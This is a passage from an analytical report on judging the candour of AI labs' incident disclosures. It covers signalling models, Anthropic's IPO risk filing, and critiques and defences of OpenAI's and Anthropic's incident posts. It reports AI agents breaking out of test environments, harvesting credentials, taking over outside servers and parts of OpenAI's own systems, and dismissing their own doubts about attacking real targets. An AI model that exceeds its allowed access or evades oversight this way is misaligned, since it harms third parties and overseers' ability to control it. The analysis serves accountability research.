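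|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full account | 4 | 14 | 6 | −4 | careful lab only |
| Full account that advertises the model | −2 | 8 | 12 | 2 | both |
| The same, with outside access | −1 | 13 | 11 | −3 | careful lab only |

In the last row, the careful lab would benefit from disclosing even if nobody believed it. Its disclosure is still credible because a careless lab would lose by copying it. An admission therefore shouldn't be dismissed just because the lab benefits from making it.

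A flat fee of 3 for every lab that disclosed would also separate them, with net costs of 1 and 11, but it would cost the careful lab more than outside access does. Spence similarly argues that once an education requirement is high enough to separate two groups of workers, raising it further only wastes the better workers' effort.

How much of the signal the advertising destroys depends on how many labs are careful. Once both kinds disclose, the audience can only rely on its general opinion of labs. If 90% of labs are careful, a disclosure is worth 9, and a careless lab still gains 1 by making one. If only half are careful, a disclosure would be worth 5 if every lab made one. That is less than the careless lab's net cost of 8, so careless labs drop out until only a quarter of them disclose. Four out of five disclosures then come from careful labs, which makes a disclosure worth 8, equal to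 the careless lab's net cost. The signal is weaker but not lost.

Labs can also pool by staying silent. Suppose there is no advertising, 90% of labs are careful, and customers don't find silence suspicious. A silent lab then gets 9, while a careful lab that disclosed would get 10 − 4 = 6. So even careful labs stay silent, which is another reason disclosure may be rare in an industry the public trusts.

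### Which costs fall harder on careless labs

Halting tests for a fixed period burdens a careful lab about as much as a careless one. A halt that lasts until the lab has found the cause of the incident is a better signal, because a lab with poor records will take longer to find it. But a careless lab can restart early and claim to have solved the problem. OpenAI's pause in early July 2026 lasted only two days and did not keep its agents off the internet. Anthropic halted promptly later that month, but any lab could have managed a short halt.

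A lab's risk of embarrassment from releasing transcripts depends on who chooses them. Suppose a careful lab and a careless lab each have 100 transcripts, and 5 of the careful lab's are embarrassing, compared with 50 of the careless lab's. If each lab picks three to publish, both can avoid embarrassment. If an outsider picks three at random, the careful lab has an 86% chance of showing nothing embarrassing and the careless lab has a 12% chance. In July, Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript of a run it chose itself, which is useful to researchers but doesn't distinguish careful labs from careless ones in this way.

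Admitting errors should hurt careless labs more than careful ones, since they have more to admit, but a lab can admit the small errors and leave out the rest. Withdrawing a claim that had made the lab look good is better evidence. Anthropic did this in September, although the prospect of METR's review makes its correction weaker evidence.

Admitting an incident often creates more legal risk for a careless lab than for a careful one. In a negligence case, a careful lab can point to its safeguards, while a careless lab's full account gives plaintiffs the evidence they need. The difference is smaller under strict liability, where taking care is no defence, and smaller still if most of the expense comes from fighting lawsuits that the lab would win.

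Delaying a model costs a lab sales and lets rivals catch up. How much the lab loses depends mainly on its competition, and a lab whose model was not ready loses nothing by describing the delay as a safety measure. A delay is more informative if it ends only when the model passes a test that outsiders have set. If a lab loses 2 units for each week of delay, a careful lab that needs two weeks to pass loses 4, and a careless lab that needs seven weeks loses 14.

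### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe the risks of its business in a filing for investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the filing misstates a material fact or omits one that the company had to include, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. This makes lying more expensive, so statements in a filing should be more credible than the same statements in a blog post.

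Anthropic took on this liability when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. The next longest in the comparison, from the quantum-computing company Quantinuum, has 50,400. The length is weak evidence of candour, because any company can easily add pages. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

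Anthropic warned in its S-1 filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Such a warning is unusual, but nobody can easily prove it false, and it gives the company a defence if investors later complain that they didn't know. A careless lab could include the same warning with little legal risk.

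Admissions about the present are stronger evidence. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's concession that its safeguards are incomplete and that people or models have already got round them. Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure how well aligned they are. These statements could put off customers as well as investors.

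The hacking incidents are the easiest part to check. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. In one case, a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic had already announced four such incidents by September, so repeating them mainly made the company legally answerable for its account.

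Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. An investor could sue if the company did have such evidence. But a lab that had hardly looked could truthfully say the same thing, so a lab is more likely to be held liable for lying than for not knowing.

Mills called the filing "unusually candid", while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued that the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Both can be right, because Mills compared Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz compared the filing with what the company has said elsewhere. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. But the quoted warnings give no such figure and attribute the concern to people inside and outside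 the company.

According to a commentary on the website The State of AI, a company might soften its language because describing the risk as bluntly as its own staff do would help plaintiffs and short sellers, though a milder version would contradict what a senior safety researcher had said in public. Legal liability can therefore make a filing both more accurate and less frank.

A risk warning can also serve as an advertisement. In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). An investor could read this as a warning about control or as a sign that the company's models are about to improve quickly. The liability would still discourage Anthropic from inventing the internal estimates behind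 the statement.

The share price doesn't show how investors took the warnings. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while US share indexes were at seven-month lows. Investors may have admired the candour, ignored it or cared more about the company's growth. They had also known about the hacking incidents for weeks before the company set the offer price.

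Filings are also less useful for comparing labs of different sizes. Companies only have to include what is material to investors, and an incident that matters to Anthropic's shareholders could be too small to matter to shareholders in Google's much larger parent company.

### The lab that finds more because it looks harder

Careful labs can look worse than careless ones because they detect more of their own incidents. Suppose a careful lab has 10 incidents in a year and finds 8 of them, while a careless lab has 30 and finds 3. If both publish everything they find and each published incident brings the same amount of bad press, the careful lab gets more than twice as much as the careless lab, which is the reverse of Spence's condition. The careful lab could reduce its bad press by searching less for incidents.

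Customers who compare only totals will conclude that the careless lab is safer, and they may keep believing it. The employers in Spence's model can correct a mistaken belief because they see how people perform after hiring them. But Spence also points out that a belief can survive because nobody acts in a way that would test it. If careful labs respond to bad press by no longer searching thoroughly for incidents, customers will never learn that a long list of incidents can come from a thorough search.

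The search can be a better signal than the number of incidents it finds, because a lab that has kept complete logs can search them with less work than one that has to reconstruct what happened. However, AI has made very large searches easier to run, so the number of transcripts searched is weak evidence of how well the lab searched them, as Anthropic's incomplete July search showed.

To compare labs' incident reports, readers need to know what share of its incidents each lab detects, as well as how many runs it had. Suppose a careful lab reports 8 incidents in 100,000 runs and a careless lab reports 3 in the same number. The careless lab looks safer, but it may have missed more incidents. An outsider could estimate each lab's detection rate by planting 20 fake incidents in its logs. If the careful lab found 16 of them, or 80%, its 8 real incidents would imply a total of 10. If the careless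 lab found 2, or 10%, its 3 would imply a total of 30. The second estimate is rough, because finding one planted incident would have implied 60 real ones and finding three would have implied 20, but all three totals are well above the careful lab's 10.

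## Telling candour from marketing

Outsiders can rarely plant fake incidents in a lab's logs. Most readers have only the lab's published account and must judge from its wording and circumstances how far to trust it. Within days of OpenAI's announcement of 21 July 2026, many had decided it was an advertisement.

### The charge

Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, made the fullest version of the charge. Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, published the essay on the legal website Lawfare on 29 July. It starts from three explanations of the attack on Hugging Face that were then going round:

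- The models got out because they were so good, which was exciting. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, found it "quite mind-blowing".
- The models got out because they were so good, which was frightening. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI renewed calls for a ban on superintelligent AI.
- The models got out because OpenAI was bad at containing them. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

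Klonick argues that OpenAI's account favoured the first two explanations. The company described models so capable and persistent that they forced their way out, and wrote nothing about negligence or a badly configured test. The remedy also brought in a customer, because OpenAI enrolled Hugging Face in a programme that gives security teams access to its models' hacking skills. Klonick claims that OpenAI described a real crisis in the way that best suited a firm preparing to sell shares, and does not think that it staged the breach.

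Klonick takes the term "criti-hype" for this from Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology. It means criticism by people who accept an industry's grandest claims about its products, so that their warnings also help to sell those products. The term fits Miotti better than OpenAI, whose post was not criticism of anyone. But the mechanism is similar, since someone warning that a model is dangerously powerful and someone boasting about it both claim that it is powerful.

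Klonick worries most about the laws that follow. The day after OpenAI's post, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. A kill switch is a remedy for a machine that is too powerful, but it does little about a company that turned off its own safeguards and exposed a third party to harm with no outside oversight. Klonick would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment, liability for harm to third parties, and security standards for internal testing.

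This last step is the weakest part of the argument, because lawmakers still asked for the duller remedies despite OpenAI's wording. Klonick says the bill would also make large developers report safety incidents, the first item on Klonick's list. According to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, Representative Greg Casar responded to OpenAI's announcement by calling for independent testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents.

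Part of the essay's factual premise also looks weaker now. Klonick concluded that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". That describes Anthropic's incidents, in which the test machines were online by mistake, but OpenAI's models had no direct internet access and escaped through a previously unknown flaw. The better evidence of carelessness at OpenAI is the series of warnings it missed between May and July. Most of that evidence appeared a month after the essay, in OpenAI's own technical report.

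#### Other critics

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" that underplayed what had happened. Gebru objected to the word "partnership" because Hugging Face had found someone breaking into its systems, and the intruder turned out to be OpenAI. OpenAI's headline was that the two companies "partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which leaves out who caused the incident.

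Others thought OpenAI was exaggerating. The newsletter post *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* took "unprecedented" and "state-of-the-art" as praise for the company's models, and pointed out that OpenAI had included a chart with its software on top. Both complaints can be right, because a disclosure can understate the company's fault and overstate the model's power.

Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, made this connection in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* Klingebiel thinks talk of a model "going rogue" moves the blame from the company to the model. The word "rogue" does not appear in OpenAI's post and seems to have come from reporters and politicians. Still, OpenAI described the attack as the models searching, inferring and exploiting, and mentioned itself mainly as the party now investigating.

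Heather Ceylan, who heads information security at the software company Box, thought the result "a little too clean" because both companies looked great. OpenAI could show off a frightening capability while appearing responsible, and Hugging Face became a prominent reference customer. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow that the post was mainly a PR announcement and only secondarily an admission.

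An older accusation concerns warnings about AI in general. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its own favour. In September 2026 he dismissed calls for an AI slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Sacks and Klonick agree that alarm can serve the labs, but Sacks wants less regulation, while Klonick wants a different kind.

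This older accusation doesn't fit incident reports well. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the companies are comfortable talking about unproven future threats because it draws attention away from present ones. The subjects they would rather avoid include "uncontrolled hacking incidents", data centres and military uses. If Shoker is right, a lab that wanted to use fear as marketing would do better to publish an essay on superintelligence than a list of the companies its models had broken into.

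### The replies

The simplest reply is that no company would choose to advertise a crime. The blogger Marcel Weiß quotes two versions of it. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, wrote that a product that goes out of control and commits felonies is "obviously not a marketing pitch, you morons". Weiß found this post in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, and Klonick credits it to Mowshowitz. J. D. Pressman argued that if the attack were a stunt, either Hugging Face had lied to the police or OpenAI had decided it was good business to give another company grounds for a criminal complaint.

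This rules out the idea that OpenAI invented or staged the attack, but it is not evidence against Klonick's claim, which is about how OpenAI described a real attack.

*A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton's column in Platformer, addresses both versions. Newton calls the stunt theory ridiculous because OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and ended up in a matter involving the police. Newton grants that OpenAI might gain by presenting a security failure as proof of extraordinary capability, but doubts that the gain outweighs the risk of having a model it can't control. The column discloses that Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, which gives Newton no obvious reason to defend OpenAI but may incline Newton to take warnings about AI seriously.

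The reply is only a partial answer, because the risk of an uncontrolled model existed whether or not OpenAI published anything. Once the attack had happened, OpenAI only had to decide how to describe it, and an impressive description may have harmed the company less than a humble one.

Boasting about a model's hacking ability can strengthen the case for stopping work on it. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires it to halt further development of a model that reaches a "critical" level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. One sign of that level is that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. When OpenAI announced that its models had used an unknown flaw, safety experts argued that the threshold had been met, Platformer reports. However, OpenAI itself decides whether the policy applies.

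Customers may also draw conclusions that hurt the company. Jake Williams of the security firm IANS Research suspected that OpenAI's controls had failed, and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again if that proved right. Hugging Face, as the victim, also had a claim against OpenAI. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, reported that ten days after the announcement Delangue was asking OpenAI to commit $100 million in computing power to help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences. Delangue's friendly quotation in OpenAI's post is weak evidence about the incident, because both companies had a good deal to gain from staying on good terms.

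The attack's value as advertising depends on what buyers already knew. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry (2026) argues that expert assessments and benchmarks had already led people to expect that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack. Buyers who knew of this evidence therefore learned less about what the models could do than about how well OpenAI was watching them, though buyers who had never read a benchmark might have been more impressed.

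None of this establishes OpenAI's motive, but readers may not need to know it. A report can serve its author and still be true, and as the arithmetic of signalling showed, a lab can profit from an admission that a careless rival would lose by copying. Labs nearly always want to look good, so readers learn more by asking what the lab has put at risk by publishing and whether anyone could find out if its report were false or misleading.

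### Six tests

A lab's intentions are invisible, but a reader can look for six things that a candid lab is more likely to provide than one that only wants publicity:

1. whether an outsider forced the lab to speak;
2. whether the lab names its own errors;
3. whether it gives denominators and raw records;
4. whether outsiders can check the account;
5. whether it compares itself favourably with rivals;
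6. whether it later corrects the account against its own interest.

The table applies them to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's July post, and what Meta and Google told the press.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced by an outsider | largely, by the victim's notice | no | yes, by a news report | yes, by a newspaper |
| Own errors | almost none in July, several in August | several | blamed its supplier | none in the press reports |
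| Denominators and raw records | little in July, much detail in August | runs searched, model's reasoning quoted | none | number of victims |
| Open to checking | partly, by the victim and two research groups | not in July, with a review by METR planned | hardly | hardly |
| Favourable comparison | a chart with its own models on top | four differences from OpenAI | similar cases at other labs | a bug bounty |
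| Corrected against interest | in part, in August | yes, in September | promised a full retrospective | too brief to need much correcting |

#### Who found it

The first test needs dates, which a lab can leave out. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion, but also wrote that its own security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", without saying when. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the team discovered it only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Both accounts are accurate, but someone who read only the July one could easily have thought that the two security teams caught the intruder at about the same time.

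A careful reader also checks what such sentences cover. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face. In August OpenAI's report revealed that at least one model that attacked the company's own systems on 19 July belonged to the Astra class, which OpenAI intended to release in a different version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, counts this as one of only two important new facts in the report. The July sentence was still true, because it covered only the attack on Hugging Face.

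#### Own errors

Hugging Face's notice of 16 July is an example of naming an error. Among its repairs, the company listed a change to its alerts, so that a serious one now reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". The intrusion had begun on a Saturday, so this comes close to admitting that nobody was watching at the weekend. Hugging Face also apologised to its users for any disruption. OpenAI, whose models did the damage, thanked Hugging Face for its collaboration but did not apologise, although Klonick calls its post an apology.

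OpenAI's July post described the test environment as "highly isolated" and said the safeguards were left out deliberately as part of the test. Both descriptions may be fair, but neither is an admission. The main lesson OpenAI drew was that safety "must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities", which applies to the whole industry.

The August report was much franker about facts. OpenAI conceded that it could have acted on earlier warnings, and Constantin (2026) led with this concession in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had used Hugging Face accounts in May, before the July attack. The agents found six access tokens that users had left exposed on the internet, used them to create a repository, and set up a small program there to relay web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July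 intrusion, so it could have explained that intrusion without mentioning the May activity.

Mowshowitz was still disappointed. In Mowshowitz's reading, staff saw the message board several times and chose not to intervene or tell their superiors, and OpenAI did not explore why. Its report quotes almost nothing from the models' reasoning and nothing from the employees'. A lab can therefore be open about events but say little about the decisions behind them, which are the part most likely to embarrass its managers.

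By this measure, Anthropic did better in July. It wrote that it should have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, that watching the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner, and that it and Irregular could both have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. Meta blamed Irregular for the same fault.

#### Denominators and raw records

On 24 July, OpenAI was mostly under pressure to release records. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asked for far more detail so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, asked for a transcript and wanted to know whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking and how it had justified its behaviour (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI had not explained how its models worked together or which of its internal controls had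 failed. Four days later it added seven bullet points, which Forlini (2026) contrasted with Hugging Face's long report in the headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

By late August OpenAI could give precise details. Its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent had found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for other agents to use. Numbers like these help a reader judge the harm, but without a denominator they don't show how often such attacks happen.

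In July, Anthropic disclosed unflattering details about its models as well as the number of runs it had searched. Mythos 5 needed an email account to upload its malicious package, and a phone number to get the account. It looked for a free number and tried several ways of raising money to buy one. When these attempts failed, it found an email provider that did not require a number. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then dismissed this concern, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that certified its secure connections and partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one.

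These details do not make the models look impressive. Anthropic stressed that Claude had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, rather than complex flaws. Klonick's charge therefore does not fit this disclosure. If Anthropic was marketing anything in July, it was its own diligence and the good conduct of its newest model. Readers who look only for boasts about power will overlook that kind of marketing.

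#### Whether outsiders can check

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack is the easiest of the four to check, partly because the victim had its own logs and published its own findings, which OpenAI couldn't control. A false account of what the agents did there would therefore have been risky. The public doesn't know who the victims were in Meta's and Google's incidents.

But OpenAI also chose to let METR and Redwood Research examine its records. Newton (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, calls this an additional voluntary step and notes that no rule had required OpenAI to publish as much as it did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found little new in OpenAI's own report but was astonished by the investigators' report, which quoted the models' reasoning at length. The investigators' findings were uncomfortable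 for OpenAI, and allowing their report put its reputation at greater risk than a press release would have.

OpenAI still set the scope of the investigation. The investigators examined how the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not how a later group of agents took over part of OpenAI's own systems. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, considers the takeover more worrying than the attack. The outside report is therefore strong evidence about the Hugging Face attack, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI was equally frank about the rest.

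#### Comparisons and reassurances

A favourable comparison can be true. Anthropic's models had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had broken out. But a lab chooses which comparisons to publish and will tend to leave out those it would lose. Anthropic's list of four differences omitted two facts that appear elsewhere in the post: its undetected incidents went back to April, and one model had continued attacking a company after recognising it as real.

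A summary can also make an incident sound less serious than the details do. Near the top of the July post, Anthropic wrote that its latest model stopped once it recognised it was on the internet. Further down, Anthropic disclosed that the model had by then scanned thousands of targets and broken into a company's application, and that it stopped when it worked out that the compromised machine was not part of the exercise.

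Both labs reassured their customers in nearly the same terms. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI wrote that the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Customers need this information, but it is also the most plainly commercial claim in either document because it concerns the product for sale. Outsiders could judge the claim if they had a published replay of the attack with the safeguards switched on.

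#### How much each test should count

The tests differ a good deal in how much they can show. Suppose a reader thinks a report is equally likely to come from a candid lab or from one that only wants publicity. Suppose also that 50% of candid reports on a serious hack contain impressive language about the model, compared with 90% of publicity-seeking ones. Impressive language then lowers the chance that the lab is candid from 50% to 36%. The drop is modest because a candid lab also has to explain how its model got in, which can involve describing impressive abilities.

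Now suppose that 30% of candid labs later correct a report against their own interest, while only 5% of publicity-seekers do. If the lab published such a correction, the chance that it is candid would rise from 36% to 77%. If it didn't, the chance would fall only to 29%, because most candid labs don't publish one either. The percentages are invented, and the tests overlap in practice, since a lab that expects outside checks is more likely to correct itself. But the example shows why critics who focused on OpenAI's adjectives were using one of the weaker tests.

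Brief statements also have an unfair advantage on these tests. A lab that publishes two sentences makes no boasts, draws few comparisons and never has to correct its analysis. Meta and Google were criticised much less for their wording than OpenAI and Anthropic were, mostly because they said so little. A missing answer should count as a failed test, because otherwise labs could do better by saying less.

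### Anthropic changes its verdict

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test. In September, after replaying the incidents, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

The four differences from OpenAI's case fared unevenly:

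| Difference claimed in July | After September |
|---|---|
| Anthropic found the incidents through its own review | still true, but the review had missed a fourth incident |
| The models used an open path and did not break out | still true |
| The failure was more operational than a fault in alignment | withdrawn |
| The newest model stopped when it realised the target was real | true of that run, but it usually continued in replays |

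The two claims about events, which a lab can read from its logs, held up. The two about how the models tend to behave held up less well, although they were more reassuring to potential Claude users. Anthropic had warned in July that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison and that it needed more tests to be confident. It still put the newest model's good behaviour at the end of its list and concluded with "cautious optimism".

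The July post contained enough evidence for readers to doubt its verdict. A model noted that an act would be wrong on the real internet, then decided from the date on a computer that the internet was not real, which looks like motivated reasoning. In all four runs against the same company, Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and carried on. Because Anthropic published these details alongside its interpretation, outsiders could dispute that interpretation six weeks before Anthropic revised it. This is the best argument for giving raw records a lot of weight, since they allow others to notice when a lab has misinterpreted its own incident.

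Anthropic got little visible credit for the correction. News coverage focused on the new incident, as in CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Fourth Likely Crime Committed By Its AI* (2026) repeated a report from the technology site The Register that what happened would have been a crime if a person had done it. Neither headline mentioned that the company had withdrawn a flattering explanation.

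Candour may not have been Anthropic's only reason for correcting the July post. METR's coming review was one incentive, and the company was weeks away from filing its prospectus. Correcting a blog post before filing is safer than having investors' lawyers find the contradiction afterwards. These motives would explain the timing, but they don't make the September findings any less damaging to the company, so a reader can rely on the findings without deciding which motive came first.

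### Does admitting it first win trust?

Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals damaging information about themselves before an opponent can. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested the tactic on mock jurors in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993). Students read or heard one of three versions of a trial. In the first, a damaging fact about one side never came up. In the second, the opposing lawyer revealed it. In the third, that side's own lawyer revealed it first, and the opposing lawyer then raised it too.

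In both a criminal and a civil case, a damaging fact did significantly less harm when the side it hurt had raised it first. Statistical analysis suggested that the jurors found that side more credible, and that this affected their verdicts.

In *Stealing Thunder* (2005), Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen studied the same question for organisations instead of courtrooms. People in their experiment rated an organisation's spokespersons as more credible when the organisation disclosed a crisis itself than when another party disclosed it first. Those who found the spokespersons more credible also tended to see the crisis as less severe.

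If these results carry over to AI labs, Anthropic should have lost less trust over Irregular's tests than Google did, since their incidents had the same cause but a newspaper reported Google's before Google did. OpenAI may also have gained a little in August, because it admitted the missed warnings in its own report, knowing that METR and Redwood Research were about to publish theirs.

The effect is likely to be smaller for AI labs. The participants judged invented cases on a single occasion, while customers and regulators follow a lab for years and can compare each statement with the last. Both studies also compare speaking first with speaking second, so they don't show that a lab does better by confessing than by keeping a secret that never comes out, which was the choice Google faced in August. In a closer test, people would read about the same AI incident, either announced by the lab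 or uncovered by a reporter, and then say whether they would still buy the product.

In the experiments, audiences gave people more credit for disclosing a damaging fact before others did, although the fact was the same and the disclosure might have been purely tactical. A publicity-seeking lab can gain that credit as easily as a candid one, so feeling reassured by an early admission is weak evidence that the lab is candid.

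The credit can disappear, however. In a 2003 follow-up study, Larissa Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams found that stealing thunder stopped working once the opposing lawyer told jurors that the tactic was being used on them. Critics who call an incident report marketing are in much the same position as that lawyer. They protect the audience from a trick when they are right, but if they say it about every report, labs will lose one of the few rewards they have for disclosing an incident before a journalist asks about it.

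## Evidence from the disclosure of cybersecurity breaches

Companies that find a hacker in their systems face a choice much like an AI lab's. They can tell customers and investors, or keep quiet and hope nobody finds out. In the United States, companies were at first largely free to choose, but since the early 2000s states and federal agencies have gradually restricted that freedom. Researchers can therefore study what companies did when they could stay silent and what changed when the law required them to disclose.

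### What companies did when they could choose

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) is the fullest study of companies' failure to disclose cyber-attacks. It covers 276 attacks on 156 publicly traded companies between 2010 and 2015. The US share-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), already expected companies to disclose attacks that did material damage, meaning damage that would matter to investors. In practice, managers had a lot of freedom to decide what was material.

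Attacks that stay secret can't be studied directly, so the researchers looked for ones that companies had hidden and outsiders had later revealed. They combined two databases of attacks, checked when each company had learned of its attack and who had made it public, and sorted the cases into three groups:

- **Disclosed.** The company announced the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time.
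- **Withheld.** The company had known for at least two days without disclosing the attack, and then an outsider discovered it. The retailer Target, for example, confirmed the theft of 40 million customers' card details only after third parties had found out.
- **Immaterial.** An outsider discovered the attack and the company said it had done no material damage. In 30 of these 86 cases the company simply ignored the reports, which the researchers counted as the same answer.

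The table shows how severe the attacks were and how the companies' share prices moved relative to the market. Severity is measured on a 0–10 index that takes into account the kind and number of records stolen.

| Group | Attacks | Average severity | Share price after 3 trading days | After 30 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 143 | 4.32 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld | 47 | 4.92 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
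| Immaterial | 86 | 3.08 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

Only the falls for withheld attacks are statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference in severity between withheld and disclosed attacks is small and could more easily be due to chance. Damage, as estimated by the companies themselves, averaged 1.8% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones, but only 32 of the 190 companies' cases had such an estimate.

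Amir and colleagues conclude that companies disclose their milder attacks and withhold the worse ones, as Dye's model of silence predicts. They also found that companies under less outside scrutiny were more likely to withhold. About 10 share analysts followed the average withholding company, compared with 14 for the average disclosing one. Withholding companies had also reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. Managers' pay may have mattered too, since companies whose top executives held more shares and options relative to their salaries withheld 33% of attacks, compared with 23% for the others.

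The conclusion depends heavily on how the study treats the third group. The study does not count an attack as withheld if the company kept it quiet and later called it immaterial, so the withheld group contains only attacks that the company did not dismiss. When the two groups of attacks that outsiders discovered are combined, the average share-price fall after three days is 0.34%, almost the same as for disclosed attacks, and the average severity is 3.7, which is lower.

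It makes sense to keep the groups apart, because companies had no duty to report immaterial attacks and some may not have known about them before outsiders did. The severity index also suggests that most of these attacks really were minor. But the finding then covers only attacks that the company did not call immaterial. Among those, the withheld ones were worse. Companies may often have stayed silent about trivial attacks too, because they saw no reason to announce them.

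This helps to explain Google's silence in 2026. Its break-ins looked mild enough that a lab in Dye's model would have disclosed them, but Google said that they did not warrant an announcement. Under the study's rules, they would probably belong in the immaterial group. OpenAI's activity on the German wiki fits the withheld group better, because its leadership had reportedly known about it for weeks before outsiders made it public.

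### How suspicious investors had to be

Amir and colleagues also estimated how strongly investors must suspect an attack before managers disclose it. The calculation has four steps:

1. In Dye's model, investors mark down a silent company by the chance that it is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average damage from hidden attacks. A company discloses only if the damage from its attack is smaller than this markdown.
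2. The average fall when outsiders revealed a withheld attack, 3.56%, stands for the damage from hidden attacks.
3. If the damage from disclosed attacks is spread evenly between zero and the largest loss that companies will admit, the average is half that largest loss. The average was 0.72%, so the largest is 1.44%.
4. The chance is therefore 1.44/3.56, or about 40%.

On this estimate, managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is at least a 40% chance that one has happened. The threshold is 45% using the three-day price falls and 69% using the companies' own damage estimates. Without the assumption that damage is evenly spread, it could be as low as 20%.

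Share price movements conflict with this estimate. If investors had suspected an attack this strongly, the share price would already have been about 1.44% lower. News of an attack that did only 0.72% of damage should then have raised the price, but it fell slightly on average. Share prices had also risen by 1% relative to the market in the days before discovery, whereas growing suspicion would have lowered them.

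The 40% is therefore better evidence of the difference in severity between withheld and disclosed attacks than of what investors believed. It can't serve as a threshold for AI labs. The study does support the weaker claim that a company loses little by staying silent while outsiders have no particular reason to suspect it.

#### Whether investors punish the silence itself

When outsiders reveal a hidden attack, investors learn about both the attack and the concealment. Among companies that gave damage estimates, the share prices of those that had hidden an attack fell about 2.3 percentage points more over three days than the damage would explain. This suggests that investors penalize concealment, though the evidence is statistically weak.

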